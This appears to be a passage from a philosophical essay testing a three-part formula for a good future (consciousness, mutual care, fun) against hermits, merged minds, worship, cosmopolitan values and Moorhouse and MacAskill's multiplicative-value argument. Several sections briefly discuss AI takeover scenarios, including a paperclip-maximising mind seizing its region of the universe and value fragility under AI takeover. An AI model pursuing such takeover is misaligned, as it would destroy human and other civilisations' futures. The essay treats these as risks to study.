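Listing five prohibitions separately from the formula is logically equivalent to adding them to it as clauses, but a separate list has a political advantage. People who disagree about whether fun includes hedonium can still agree to forbid torture, and they can revise one prohibition without reopening an argument about the good life. They still need the positive formula, because an empty universe violates none of the prohibitions.

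People agree on only part of the list. Nearly everybody would support a ban on leaving people in torment or killing them to make room for others, even if they disagreed about the reasons. Petersen would not support a ban on willing servants, and a ban on identical copies would puzzle most people. A list limited to widely accepted bans would therefore contain only the first two and leave the Klaras and the managed society open to debate. Even those two bans could do harm if people enforced them too zealously. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society can become so afraid of moral error that it turns overbearing and paranoid. If officials searched every home in the galaxy for hidden suffering, they would soon create another managed society.

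## Good futures the formula might shut out

Every repair so far has added a condition, but adding conditions can't make the formula include a good future that it excludes. Only a looser reading of its words can do that. For example, someone who thinks the formula wrongly excludes hermits can try to read "care about each other" in a way that includes them.

Reading the clauses more loosely risks readmitting bad futures along with good ones. In the earlier example of 100 possible futures, the three-clause criterion excluded 76, of which only 2 were good. Suppose a looser reading readmits both good futures and *k* bad ones. If wrongly accepting a future is *w* times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, the looser reading is an improvement only if *wk* is less than 2. When the two errors are equally harmful, that means readmitting at most one bad future. A looser reading therefore has to be precise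 enough that each clause still excludes the futures it was meant to exclude.

### Hermits and merged minds

Octopuses are clever and mostly live alone, and in most species the mother dies around the time her eggs hatch. Suppose a similar species developed science, and its members spent long lives exploring the ocean, solving puzzles and avoiding one another. They would be conscious and have fun, but their future would fail the formula because they wouldn't care about each other.

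Human hermits are much less of a problem. If the formula requires only that most people care about others, it allows for plenty of hermits and shuts out solitude only when nearly everyone is solitary. Hermits can also care about others. Simeon Stylites, a Christian saint who lived on top of a pillar in Syria for more than thirty years, gave advice to the pilgrims who came to see him.

We could admit the octopuses by reading the clause as requiring only that the beings *would* care about each other if they met. Kindly octopuses would then pass, though indifferent ones would still fail. But a future in which each person lives alone in an experience machine would also pass if those people were affectionate, even though they never meet anyone real. This reading still excludes the society whose favourite sport is humiliation, but it no longer rules out isolated lives in experience machines, which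 is one of the main reasons for having the clause.

It may be better to accept that the formula wrongly excludes the octopuses. Company may be one of the best things in life only for creatures like us. The mistake may also be rare, because a species whose members never taught each other anything would struggle to develop science.

The formula might also shut out a civilisation whose members merged into a single mind that remembered being all of them, because that mind would have no one else to care about. It could pass on a logical technicality, since "every being cares about every other being" is true when there is only one being. But so could a mind that was alone because it had murdered everybody else.

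A more sensible reading applies the clause about caring for each other to the parts of the merged mind. If the mind still contains distinct points of view that take account of one another's interests, something like care survives inside it. *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, a note about the very distant future, allows that a person's future self might have merged with others "quite fully". It presents this as acceptable because people should probably grow up together anyway, and what each of us values already depends on other people. On this reading, a merged mind whose parts had no regard for each other would still fail.

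If a merger leaves no separate parts, we can judge it only by how it happened. A mind that formed because its members loved each other and chose to join might be indistinguishable from one that absorbed its neighbours by force. The repaired formula's condition about killing or driving out earlier people would exclude the second, if it also covers absorbing people against their will.

### Peace, worship and hard work

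In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith calls "Fun" "an off-putting and under-selling summary of Utopia". A Buddhist monk who has spent decades learning to want less would probably agree, and might see fun as one more thing to give up. But the Greek philosopher Epicurus thought the highest pleasure was freedom from pain and anxiety, and if he was right, a peaceful monk's life can count as fun.

If "fun" includes peace, it could also include hedonium, since a mind in permanent bliss is not anxious about anything. Unlike such a mind, the monk notices when another monk falls ill and gets up to help. His days also vary, and prayer was one of the pleasures that Fischer thought people could repeat forever. We can therefore count peace as fun when the person at peace still responds to other people and to events, which includes contemplatives but excludes hedonium.

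Worship is harder to fit into the formula. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased several conversations about changing values between the economist Robin Hanson and other writers. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson listed things that people of the past would miss in today's world, including worship of their gods, respect for elders and family lineage, and obedience to authority. People with those values might find the formula childish, because it requires nothing higher than the beings themselves.

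The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that much ancient religion was a kind of bargain. Somebody who worshipped Apollo for practical reasons would be content to stop if those reasons disappeared. This fits a farmer sacrificing a goat for rain, but not a nun who has given her life to God. She may still meet the formula's requirement of fun, because many religious people describe great joy in worship. But others don't feel that joy. Mother Teresa carried on with her work even though her private letters describe a sense of God's absence that lasted for most of the second half of her life.

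The repaired formula might also shut out some kinds of achievement. It requires only that people enjoy their lives as a whole, so it allows for what climbers call "type two fun", which is miserable at the time and enjoyable afterwards. But a composer might struggle unhappily for decades, never enjoy his success, and still believe that the music was worth it.

We can admit him and Mother Teresa by relying on the words "nearly all", which let a civilisation include some people who sacrifice their own enjoyment for something else. This is better than reading "having fun" as "living in a way they think worthwhile", which is much too broad. A conscious machine that wants only paperclips, and feels no pleasure when it gets them, might think its life worthwhile too. On that reading, the clause would become a version of the preference criterion, with the same defects.

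A galaxy of joyless composers would still fail the formula, and it is hard to see whom their work is for if nobody ever enjoys the music. Believers can answer the same question about worship by saying that it is for God. That answer does not fit even a generous reading of the formula, because if a god's glory is what makes a future good, the inhabitants' enjoyment is at most a side effect.

### A universe left alone

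The formula doesn't require any particular population size, so the inhabitants of one happy planet could leave the rest of the universe as an untouched reserve and still clearly satisfy it. A universe with no conscious beings fails, as it should if an unseen landscape has no value, but a reserve full of wild animals is a harder case.

Many animals are probably conscious, and some care for their young and play. But a female cod can lay millions of eggs, and if the population is stable, only about two of her offspring survive to replace their parents. If the hatchlings can suffer, short and painful lives may greatly outnumber good ones. The repaired formula also requires people to end any torment they know about and can end. The wardens of a wild reserve would therefore have to protect the gazelles from the lions, and the reserve would soon no longer be wild.

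Suffering-focused writers would say the formula is right to rule out this future, while those who value wild nature for itself would disagree. We could satisfy the second group by deciding that "someone" in torment means only a being that can make choices about its own life, but that reading would also permit factory farms and remove much of the protection the condition was meant to provide. The formula should therefore probably still rule out reserves where animals suffer terribly. Lifeless planets don't raise this problem, and every planet we have explored beyond Earth appears to be lifeless.

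Keeping settlers out for billions of years could also do harm. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson calls a civilisation that never leaves its solar system "quiet", and thinks it could stay that way only by controlling its descendants so they don't change much. A reserve that everyone wants would satisfy the formula, but one that depends on permanent control might become another managed society.

### Goods we have no word for

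A commenter on Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) listed human pursuits that nobody could have predicted from natural selection, such as poetry, chess, comedy and monasticism. If an observer in the age of the dinosaurs had defined a good future for small mammals as one where they were warm, fed and close to their young, that criterion would have omitted nearly everything on the list.

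This omission would have done little harm, though. Humans who enjoy comedy can also be warm and fed, and the three-part formula likewise allows unknown goods besides its own. A future fails the formula only if the new goods replace consciousness, care or fun.

Carlsmith imagines aliens who examine our minds and conclude that we are not "schmonscious", because our introspection doesn't work exactly as theirs does. If they then ignored our interests, we would think they had made an absurd mistake. We might be making the same mistake when we ask whether they are conscious.

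We could avoid shutting out good futures by reading "conscious" as "having whatever makes a being matter" and reading the other two clauses just as broadly. The formula would then require beings who matter, have good relationships and live well, and every good future would pass. But nobody could use it to settle a disagreement, because two people who disagreed about whether a future was good would also disagree about whether it passed.

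Hanson describes a similar slide in a conversation with the AI researcher Katja Grace. Somebody who loves a particular song might not mind if people forgot it, as long as they still liked hip hop. She might then not mind losing hip hop as long as there was music, or losing music as long as people enjoyed something else that was difficult and allowed for skill. He is bothered that no principle determines where to stop. Grace answers that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

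Grace's answer doesn't settle how abstractly she should describe what she values. Under the counting rule, she should probably move to a more abstract description only while the good futures this admits outweigh the bad ones. Replacing "hip hop" with "music" admits many good futures and hardly any bad ones. Grace also mentions a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. She is fairly sure that this world lacks what she cares about, even though she can't say exactly what that is. If a description is so abstract that the ledger world satisfies it, she should go back to a more specific one.

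### Welcoming strange minds

People who take the cosmopolitan view want to include octopuses and aliens. In an encyclopedia article on cosmopolitan value, Yudkowsky explains that "cosmopolitan" literally means "of the city of the cosmos". Soares hopes for descendants whose goals would baffle him, as children have always baffled their parents.

Somebody who embraced every possible value equally would have no preferences, and would have to welcome sadists as much as musicians. So a cosmopolitan has to decide which differences to embrace. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the claim that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan. A mind that wants only paperclips would not value its neighbours' poetry, and could use their atoms to make more paperclips. If such a mind is the first to become powerful in its region of the universe, it can prevent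 any other civilisation from ever existing there.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this "a cosmic paradox of tolerance". In 1945, the philosopher Karl Popper used "paradox of tolerance" to describe the danger that a society which tolerates even the intolerant without limit will end up with no tolerance. On the cosmic scale, people who want a diverse and surprising future can't hand it over to a mind that would make everything the same.

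Someone can consistently welcome strange futures and still expect to be horrified by what most strange minds would create. Similarly, an editor might be open to poems on any subject and in any language, and still reject nearly every random string of letters as gibberish. This analogy doesn't establish how many possible minds are like gibberish, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no way of counting them.

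Their restriction limits a mind's power, not its opinions, so they can still allow a diverse civilisation in the distant future to create a few minds that are not cosmopolitan. The formula allows this too, because it doesn't require every mind in the universe to be caring or even conscious.

The guardrails Yudkowsky and Soares ask for would have to last. If indifferent minds begin as a millionth of the population and multiply 1 percent a year faster than everyone else, they will be half of it in about 1,400 years. Yudkowsky and Soares also dislike "top-down" and tightly controlled futures, so the guardrails must hold back this growing group without managing everybody.

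If such a mind feels nothing, creating it wrongs nobody, so the hope that it would be interesting is reason enough to make it. But if it is conscious, its makers are creating someone partly as a curiosity, with values that will always put it at odds with its neighbours. Like the designed servants, it might never complain, but its makers should want its life to be good for it too.

### What strangers themselves want

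Cosmopolitans can still welcome strangers only on their own terms. In the discussion under Soares's 2023 parable, a critic argued that humans care a little about what other creatures want, even powerless ones. Someone who is kind to cows wants the cows in front of her to get what they want, rather than to fill a field with the best possible cow-shaped objects.

Soares doubted this. He said he might satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish if it cost five dollars, but he would rather spend the money satisfying them in a way that eventually led them to become wiser and learn the meaning of friendship.

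Ordinary fish probably don't satisfy the three-part formula, but fish who had learned the meaning of friendship would. An agent using the formula as a target would therefore have a reason to change the fish, whether or not they wanted to change. The critic imagined a weak alien species waiting for humans to arrive. Some of the aliens fear that the humans will "improve" them, rather than kill them, but so drastically that they might as well have died. The critic thought most humans would ask the aliens, find out that they hated the idea, and try something else.

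Soares replied that granting wishes can also do great harm. Many teenagers have terrible philosophies, and some might commit themselves to one permanently if they had the power. Another participant asked why humans couldn't leave the aliens alone and give them no new powers. This seems right. The risk of granting foolish wishes is a reason to be careful about helping, but it doesn't justify remaking somebody against her will.

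A third participant hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind if the future contained no chickens. People can care about what existing creatures want without wanting there to be more of them. Someone could use the formula to decide which new beings to create, and let existing beings decide what happens to themselves.

Carlsmith defends a similar view using ideas from political liberalism. He imagines a society like ours that also includes a group of people who love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they spend their own money on paperclips, which they stack neatly in their garages. Most liberals would say this is the group's own business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music.

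Carlsmith uses the phrase "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs, such as their own garage. Anyone who judges whole worlds by how much welfare, beauty or fun they contain will have such preferences, because those worlds include what happens in everyone's garage. The three-part formula is also a standard for judging whole worlds, so people who use it will have meddling preferences too. Carlsmith argues that disapproving of what someone does in their garage doesn't give you a right to break in.

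Carlsmith applies this to an entire civilisation. Suppose a human wakes up among peaceful aliens who spend all their resources on paperclips, with no suffering and very little happiness. The aliens' future fails the formula, but Carlsmith thinks the human should mostly leave them alone, even if the human is strong enough to take over. The human might escape to another planet, but shouldn't turn the aliens' factories into places for having fun.

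Torture may justify outside intervention even when it happens in private. In *Three Worlds Collide*, a story by Yudkowsky, humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children, and the humans decide to intervene. Carlsmith thinks preventing such harm can justify crossing a boundary, usually because someone inside has already violated someone else's. This matches a distinction in the repaired formula. Outsiders may have a right to step in when a civilisation leaves people in torment, but they can at most regret it when its members are merely solitary or joyless.

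Nozick's framework for many communities depends on a similar restraint. If people observe it, they do much less harm when they wrongly reject a good future. The solitary octopuses lose nothing if we believe they are missing out, as long as we don't force them to be social.

Boundaries don't settle every dispute. Carlsmith asks, for example, whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich lovers of paperclips to help poor lovers of staples. Boundaries also don't settle who may use the distant galaxies, which nobody owns. Suppose the paperclip lovers gradually come to control most of the economy by honest work, leave everyone else plenty of space, and turn nearly all the reachable galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste. But he thinks the conflict would be more like a race to settle empty land than a war against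 an invader, and would not justify as much force as an invasion would.

### Whether values should stay the same

Hanson objects more basically to any attempt to make the future conform to present values. In Lantz's paraphrase, he tells Grace that values about family, work, gender and religion have changed enormously. Foragers became farmers and acquired farmers' values, and as people have grown richer, they have partly returned to forager values. He asks why our descendants shouldn't choose what they become, as we did. He adds that people in 1960 would have done badly if they had tried to decide what all future computers could be like.

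Grace suspects that the changes are mostly superficial. She wouldn't mind if her tastes in food changed, but she wants to keep having food she enjoys. Hanson answers that people often can't tell which of their values are fundamental. For example, they may not know whether they want profits so that others will like them, or want to be liked so that they can make profits. He also claims that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, which casts doubt on happiness as a value that never changes.

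In his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Hanson takes the book to argue that future AIs will be joyless and will kill us, because joyful minds are rare and nobody can predict what a mind will want outside the conditions that shaped it. He objects that the same reasoning would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training. He also doubts the premises, and thinks that joy and happiness are probably common. If he is right, defenders of the formula have less to fear from changing values, because most changes to minds would leave them able to have fun.

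Past changes in values are also less of a problem for the three-part formula than for a longer criterion. Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy that had the values of China in 2000 BC, though they aren't his own. Such a galaxy would satisfy the formula if its people enjoyed their lives and loved their families. None of the changes on Hanson's list would make a future fail, because the formula sets no requirements about gods, elders, authority or romance and excludes only changes that would end consciousness, affection or enjoyment.

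Values have always changed, but that doesn't mean every further change would be good, and Hanson no longer regards the process as safe. In *AI Vs. Human Value Drift*, a September 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that fast cultural change over the last century and a half is making human societies maladaptive. He adds that for many recent changes in moral views, nobody can point to arguments that caused the change and would also have persuaded our ancestors. His main complaint now is that people who fear that the values of AIs will drift are inconsistent, because they seldom fear the same thing about humans. The formula avoids this inconsistency because it applies the same three conditions to human and artificial descendants.

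Hanson also argues that we should accept very different successors because they are our descendants. He uses the word in a technical sense from evolutionary theory. In Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a descendant is roughly anything that we cause to exist and that shares our tendencies, including novels, AIs and even pebbles that somebody kicks into other pebbles. He thinks advanced AIs deserve particular indulgence because they inherit so much of our culture. But as a commenter on the post objects, people rarely value descendants simply as descendants. They love particular people, and humanity in general. Inheriting our culture may make AIs more likely to have lives we would admire, but it can't be what makes those lives good.

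A commenter on Grace's post *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* proposes learning how to judge particular directions of change before allowing very much of it. People might have a billion years to settle other stars, and the commenter thinks it is worth spending more than the next ten on this question. Even a million years would be only 0.1 percent of the time. The danger is that people never feel ready. Hanson believes that people learn many things by doing them, and that thinking about computers for twenty years starting in 1960, without building any, would have taught them little. If he is right, people will have to learn which changes are good by trying small ones and seeing how they turn out.

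### Telling a profound future from a meaningless one

Suppose you see videos of two futures a million years from now. In the first, alien AIs replaced everything human almost immediately. In the second, humans spent the million years growing into beings the size of galaxies. You understand nothing in either video. *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* asks whether you still have a reason to prefer the second.

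Some of today's projects, such as understanding the world, raising families and teaching, could continue for a very long time, and a careful viewer might recognise them in the second video. Similarly, a modern species shares more with its ancestors from a given period than with most other species alive then. The galaxy-beings' own culture and laws would also have guided their development. We value that guidance partly for itself, but mostly because we expect people who start from what we care about to notice and pursue what is worthwhile.

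The videos are a poor way to judge because they show only the result. To evaluate the second future properly, you might have to work through its important decisions in the order people made them, hear the arguments on each side, try some of the experiences, and become intelligent enough to follow it all. On a smaller scale, someone who had heard only unaccompanied singing might hear a string quartet as noise, but she could come to love it by learning about harmony and instruments one step at a time.

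How a change came about can help us judge goods we have no word for. Suppose future beings have replaced fun with something else. If each generation could explain to the one before it why the change was an improvement, we have some reason to read "fun" as including whatever it became. We wouldn't have that reason if a machine had installed the new state all at once. Because this generous reading depends on a particular history, it doesn't include everything that somebody might call good, and the requirement that beings have fun still rules some futures out.

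Even gradual change does not guarantee that a civilisation keeps what is essential. Suppose it goes through 1,000 major changes, each with a 0.1 percent chance of destroying something essential. Its chance of getting through all of them safely is about 37 percent if nobody notices the losses, but about 90 percent if people notice and reverse nine out of ten of them. A sudden jump prevents such corrections because nobody who remembers what was lost is still there to restore it.

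According to the note on alien futures, if you spent a million years working all this out by yourself, you would probably change so much that the galaxy-beings' world would still seem empty to you, and yours might seem empty to them. Similarly, a child could grow up to be a mathematician or a composer, and in either case believe that the other life would have been much worse. The note doesn't conclude that every gradual path is equally good, and it accepts that a civilisation really could go wrong. It recommends developing together with other people, so that you can influence each other's judgement.

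Aliens have no history that leads back to us, so we can't trace their goods to ours in this way. This doesn't make their lives meaningless, since they may have an equally long and thoughtful history of their own. We could learn it from them, including what they tried and gave up, and what they would miss if it disappeared. If they are like the octopuses and would rather not talk to us, we may never find out whether they are living well, and should probably leave them alone.

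## How far a qualifying future can fall short of the best

A future can satisfy the three-part formula and every repair to it, yet on some moral views achieve almost none of what was possible. For example, ten thousand people might live on one small planet for a million years, with nobody living anywhere else. They are fond of one another, enjoy their varied lives, and never leave anyone in torment. But the same civilisation could have settled thousands of galaxies and filled them with lives at least as good.

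The formula can't measure this loss because it only classifies futures as passing or failing. To estimate the loss, we need an account of how a future's value depends on what it contains.

### Losing a single dimension

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that unless the future inherits human morality reliably and in detail, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". He thought human value has many dimensions and that removing just one can remove nearly all the value of the future. He claimed this for several dimensions, but not for every one.

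One of his examples is an agent that makes real discoveries but feels nothing. Another lacks only a dislike of repetition, and replays one superb experience forever. A third is its own experience machine, and feels as if it has helped a friend or found the perfect lover when it has done neither.

The three-part formula excludes all of these futures, at least if fun requires more than endless repetition. But near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky's list of what he would prefer includes "learning, discovering, freely choosing" and omits sympathy, one of the three qualities he singled out elsewhere in the same year. He had thought about this for years and still left something important off each list, so the formula probably omits more than the goods already mentioned.

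How much it matters that the list omits something depends on how strongly people optimise for what is on it. Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024) treats fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Two town planners who disagree only about the value of novelty would probably design similar towns, but if each could rearrange a galaxy to contain as much value as possible, the two galaxies might have nothing in common.

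A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that his argument works only if a single AI takes over quickly and never has to compete. Parrots and dogs suffer from monotony, but spiders and sea urchins don't seem to. The commenter thought this was because animals with large brains and long lives have to keep learning in a changing environment. If competition continues, minds that never tire of one activity will lose to minds that do. On this view, we should study the conditions that produced curiosity, consciousness and affection and try to keep the future within them, rather than try to write down human values and install them in a machine.

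This suggestion is reasonable for anyone who doubts that a list can be complete. But the earlier doubts about whether competition produces care apply to curiosity too, and the animals in the comparison all share ancestors and a planet. The proposal also still needs a short list of values, because checking whether the conditions work means checking whether the minds they produce are curious, conscious and affectionate. Good conditions might also protect a civilisation from emptiness but leave it far short of the best it could achieve.

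### Value as a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay *No Easy Eutopia* makes a more systematic case that good futures can fall far short of the best. It first defines what it means for one future to be, say, half as good as another. A *best feasible future* is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity, and has a value of 1. Extinction, with no morally valuable successors, has a value of 0. Any other future has a value of *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise.

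A future is *mostly great* if its value is at least 0.5, and a *eutopia*, or near-best future, if its value is at least 0.9. Calling a future less than half as good as the best means judging it worse than a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. That judgement doesn't commit anyone to taking the gamble, since, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, someone could hope for the gamble and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

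The scale only works for people who can morally rank any two prospects, or judge them equally good. Their rankings must also be consistent in the ways that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. For example, someone who ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the requirement to rank everything "a very substantive assumption". The scale can't represent the view of someone who thinks that a galaxy of musicians and a galaxy of mathematicians are both wonderful, but that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal.

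Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe *common-sense utopia*, a future that most people would be delighted with. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science continues safely, the Earth is a natural paradise, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital minds. If these people also care about each other, common-sense utopia easily meets the three-part formula.

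Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is probably better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious, and most people's first reaction is surely to disagree. A person they call an easygoing liberal would object that people in common-sense utopia live as they want to, and that hardly anything could be worth risking it for.

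### Flaws that nobody complains about

History partly supports their suspicion. Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, or other severe injustices. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that moral beliefs, rather than poverty, often caused these injustices, and that even the victims did not always recognize them as wrong. Today's world also looks deeply flawed from many perspectives. Farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million deaths a year, many religious people think most of humanity follows the wrong faith, and socialists see extreme inequality nearly everywhere.

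These perspectives contradict each other, so they can't all be right. But the argument holds if just one of them is right, or if some view that nobody has thought of is. It shows that a society can have a severe flaw without noticing it. This is a good reason to distrust an immediate impression that common-sense utopia has no such flaw, though it doesn't prove that it has one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore list mistakes that a rich, free and contented society could make. Several have come up already, including banned pleasures, identical lives and the wrong theory of wellbeing. Population size is a harder problem, because people who never exist can't object. Philosophers also disagree about how to compare populations. On the total view, we add up everyone's wellbeing, while on critical-level views, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold.

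An example shows how far these views can diverge. Suppose a planet can support either 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 10 each or 100 people with a wellbeing of 50 each:

| View | 1,000 people at 10 | 100 people at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Critical level of 9 | 1,000 | 4,100 |
| Critical level of 12 | −2,000 | 3,800 |

The people in either population could all be conscious, care about each other and have fun. On the total view, the small population has only half the value the planet could have supported. With a critical level of 12, the large population is worse than an empty planet. Every choice does badly on at least one of the three views, and the inhabitants' satisfaction doesn't help decide between them.

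If people own digital minds as they now own software, the minds might be content but have much worse lives than they could have had. If death is bad in itself, switching off a program that has finished its task could be a tragedy that happens billions of times a day. On the other hand, if digital minds could vote, they could multiply until they had most of the votes, and anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important might then regard nearly everything as lost.

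A civilisation could also use its resources too early. Suppose people in the year 2100 care 2 percent less about each successive year. They consider a policy that makes the next year better by 1 unit and every year from 2300 onwards, after they have all died, worse by half a unit. Discounted at their rate, the losses add up to only about 0.44 units, less than the gain, so they accept the policy. Over a million years, the actual losses come to about 500,000 units.

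Other items on the list are stranger, such as failing to make deals with whoever may be running our universe as a simulation, and some readers will find them absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill would probably reply that many serious moral ideas once seemed absurd too, and that the most important mistake may not be on anybody's list. But the more ordinary mistakes are enough for their argument if at least one of them can destroy most of a future's value.

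### Multiplying the factors

Whether one mistake can do so much damage depends on how the parts of a good future combine. If the future's value is the sum of five equally important goods, losing one removes 20 percent of the value, but if it is their product, losing one removes all of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the analogy of a person who has good friends, a good job and plenty of money but also has severe depression. She is only one problem away from an excellent life, but her wellbeing may be closer to an average person's than to that of someone without that problem.

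An example with six factors, each scored from 0 to 1, illustrates the effect. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would raise the product to 0.64. A civilisation that looked excellent in nearly every respect could therefore have lost almost all of its potential value.

In one toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 1/2, and the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so with *N* factors the expected value is 1/2*ᴺ*. With five factors, it is 1/32, or about 0.03. The median future is then worth less than 0.01, one at the 75th percentile about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48.

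A best feasible future is defined as one at the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 in this model. A mostly-great future must reach at least half of that, or 0.32, and only about 0.6 percent of futures do. If the model is right, mostly-great futures are very rare unless somebody aims for them.

Even when a civilisation scores well on every factor, the product shrinks as the number of factors grows. If consciousness, care and fun were the only factors and a civilisation scored 0.8 on each, the product would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. With seven more factors, also at 0.8, it would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. To keep a product of ten factors above 0.5, a civilisation would have to average more than 0.93. So the more goods the formula has left out, the less we can infer about a future's value from its success on the three clauses.

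All of this depends on assumptions that Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate but don't prove. The factors are unlikely to be independent. For example, a civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also think well about population size. If, in the extreme case, all five factors always have the same score, the average value of the future rises from 1/32 to 1/6, although each factor still averages 1/2. The share of futures that are mostly great rises from 0.6 percent to about 13 percent.

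The range of scores matters just as much. If each of the five factors scored between 0.8 and 1, the average future would be worth about 0.59, and even the worst would be worth 0.33. A score near 0 is plausible for happiness, because a future could be full of misery. It is less plausible for a factor such as the variety of people's lives, because free people rarely end up identical.

The claim that the factors multiply is also a strong one. It seems right for consciousness, because no amount of knowledge makes up for having nobody there to enjoy it. But if a world full of happy friends had very little art, most of us would say that it lacked something, not that it was nearly worthless. Probably a few factors multiply and many others add. If so, how strong the formula is depends on whether its three clauses name all the factors that multiply or miss some that nobody has noticed.

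Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that a psychological tendency makes us underestimate the number of missing factors. People often believe that a better job or a bigger house would make their lives almost perfect, then get it and want something else. A civilisation approaching utopia might likewise keep finding more to want. This is a good explanation of why common-sense utopia could seem better than it is. But someone who keeps wanting more after every improvement may also be failing to appreciate what she already has. The tendency distorts judgements both before and after the improvement, so we can't use it to decide which to trust.

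### Fussy and easygoing views

Besides using the toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask which moral views would count a wide range of futures as mostly great. They call a view *easygoing* if many of the likely futures come close to the best by its standard, and *fussy* if very few do, perhaps fewer than 1 percent. For this comparison, they assume that humanity survives but that people try no harder than today to bring about the very best outcomes.

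On some views, value is linear in resources, meaning that twice as much matter and energy, used equally well, produces twice as much value. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everybody's wellbeing, is the standard example. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could in principle affect 20 billion galaxies. A perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, and common-sense utopia, which occupies a single solar system, would achieve far less.

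Spreading everywhere would not be enough either. On a linear view, each region contributes separately to the total, so the best future repeats the most valuable arrangement of matter in every region. That arrangement might be an entire planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. A civilisation of affectionate, playful people that used every galaxy but got only a tenth of the possible value from each would score 0.1. To be mostly great, it would have to use most of the available resources for something at least half as good as the best possible thing.

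How demanding this is depends on how much better the best uses of matter are than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap is enormous, and offer some evidence from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoyevsky thought someone might trade ten years of life for the few seconds of happiness that accompanied his epilepsy. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

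Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that Russell and Dostoyevsky were probably exaggerating. Intensity is also not the same as value, since pain can be intense too. But the argument doesn't need precise figures. The two writers' brains were very similar, and designed minds could differ from both far more than they differed from each other. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ordinary happy lives were more than half as good as the best that a whole galaxy's matter could support.

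The most obvious way to avoid this conclusion is to reject linear views, which many people have reason to do anyway. Linear views imply that a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people find that fanatical. One alternative is that value is bounded, so additional good things matter less and less and the total never exceeds a fixed limit.

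Most bounded views are also fussy. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, the difference humanity can make depends on how much value already exists. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can see, and may contain an immense number of alien civilisations. In that case, anything humanity does would add only a tiny amount to the total. A small enough piece of a curve is almost straight, so the view is linear for practical purposes.

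An easygoing view therefore has to put the limit on the difference that *humanity* makes. The limit must also be low enough that something like common-sense utopia reaches at least half of it. Even then, the result depends on whether the view applies the limit to goods and bads separately and then combines them, or subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the limit to what remains.

A simple formula shows the difference. Let one unit be the amount of good in common-sense utopia, and let *x* units of good have a value of *x*/(*x* + 1), which never quite reaches 1. Bads work the same way with a minus sign. Common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5. The part of the universe that humanity could affect contains about 10²² stars, so suppose a civilisation fills all of them, with one unit of good or bad at each:

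| Future | Goods and bads separate | Goods and bads together |
|---|---|---|
| Good at every star | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bad at one star | Just under 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Bad at ten stars | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Bad at 30 percent of the stars | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Half good and half bad, plus one extra good star | 0.00 | 0.50 |

When the view counts goods and bads separately, a single bad star out of 10²² is enough to prevent a mostly-great future, because the goods have almost reached their limit and more of them can't make up for the first few bads. The same fraction of the world's wealth today, which is roughly $400 trillion, would be around four millionths of a cent. If bads weigh more than goods, or have no limit, even less would be enough.

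Suffering-focused readers will welcome this, but it makes a near-best future almost impossible to reach. Two sections ago, a repaired version of the formula allowed 100 people out of 100 billion to have terrible luck. By this standard, a galaxy-spanning civilisation with the same rate of terrible luck would be worth almost nothing compared with one that had none.

Counting goods and bads together gives an easygoing view, but it has a strange implication, shown in the last row of the table. A future with equal amounts of happiness and torment is worth 0, the same as extinction, and adding one happy solar system makes it as good as common-sense utopia, a much bigger difference than anyone would expect from so small an addition. Moorhouse and MacAskill also object that such a view can rank option A above option B even when B is at least as likely to bring the total value of the universe up to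 any given level, and more likely for some levels. This can happen because the view ranks options by humanity's contribution rather than by the total.

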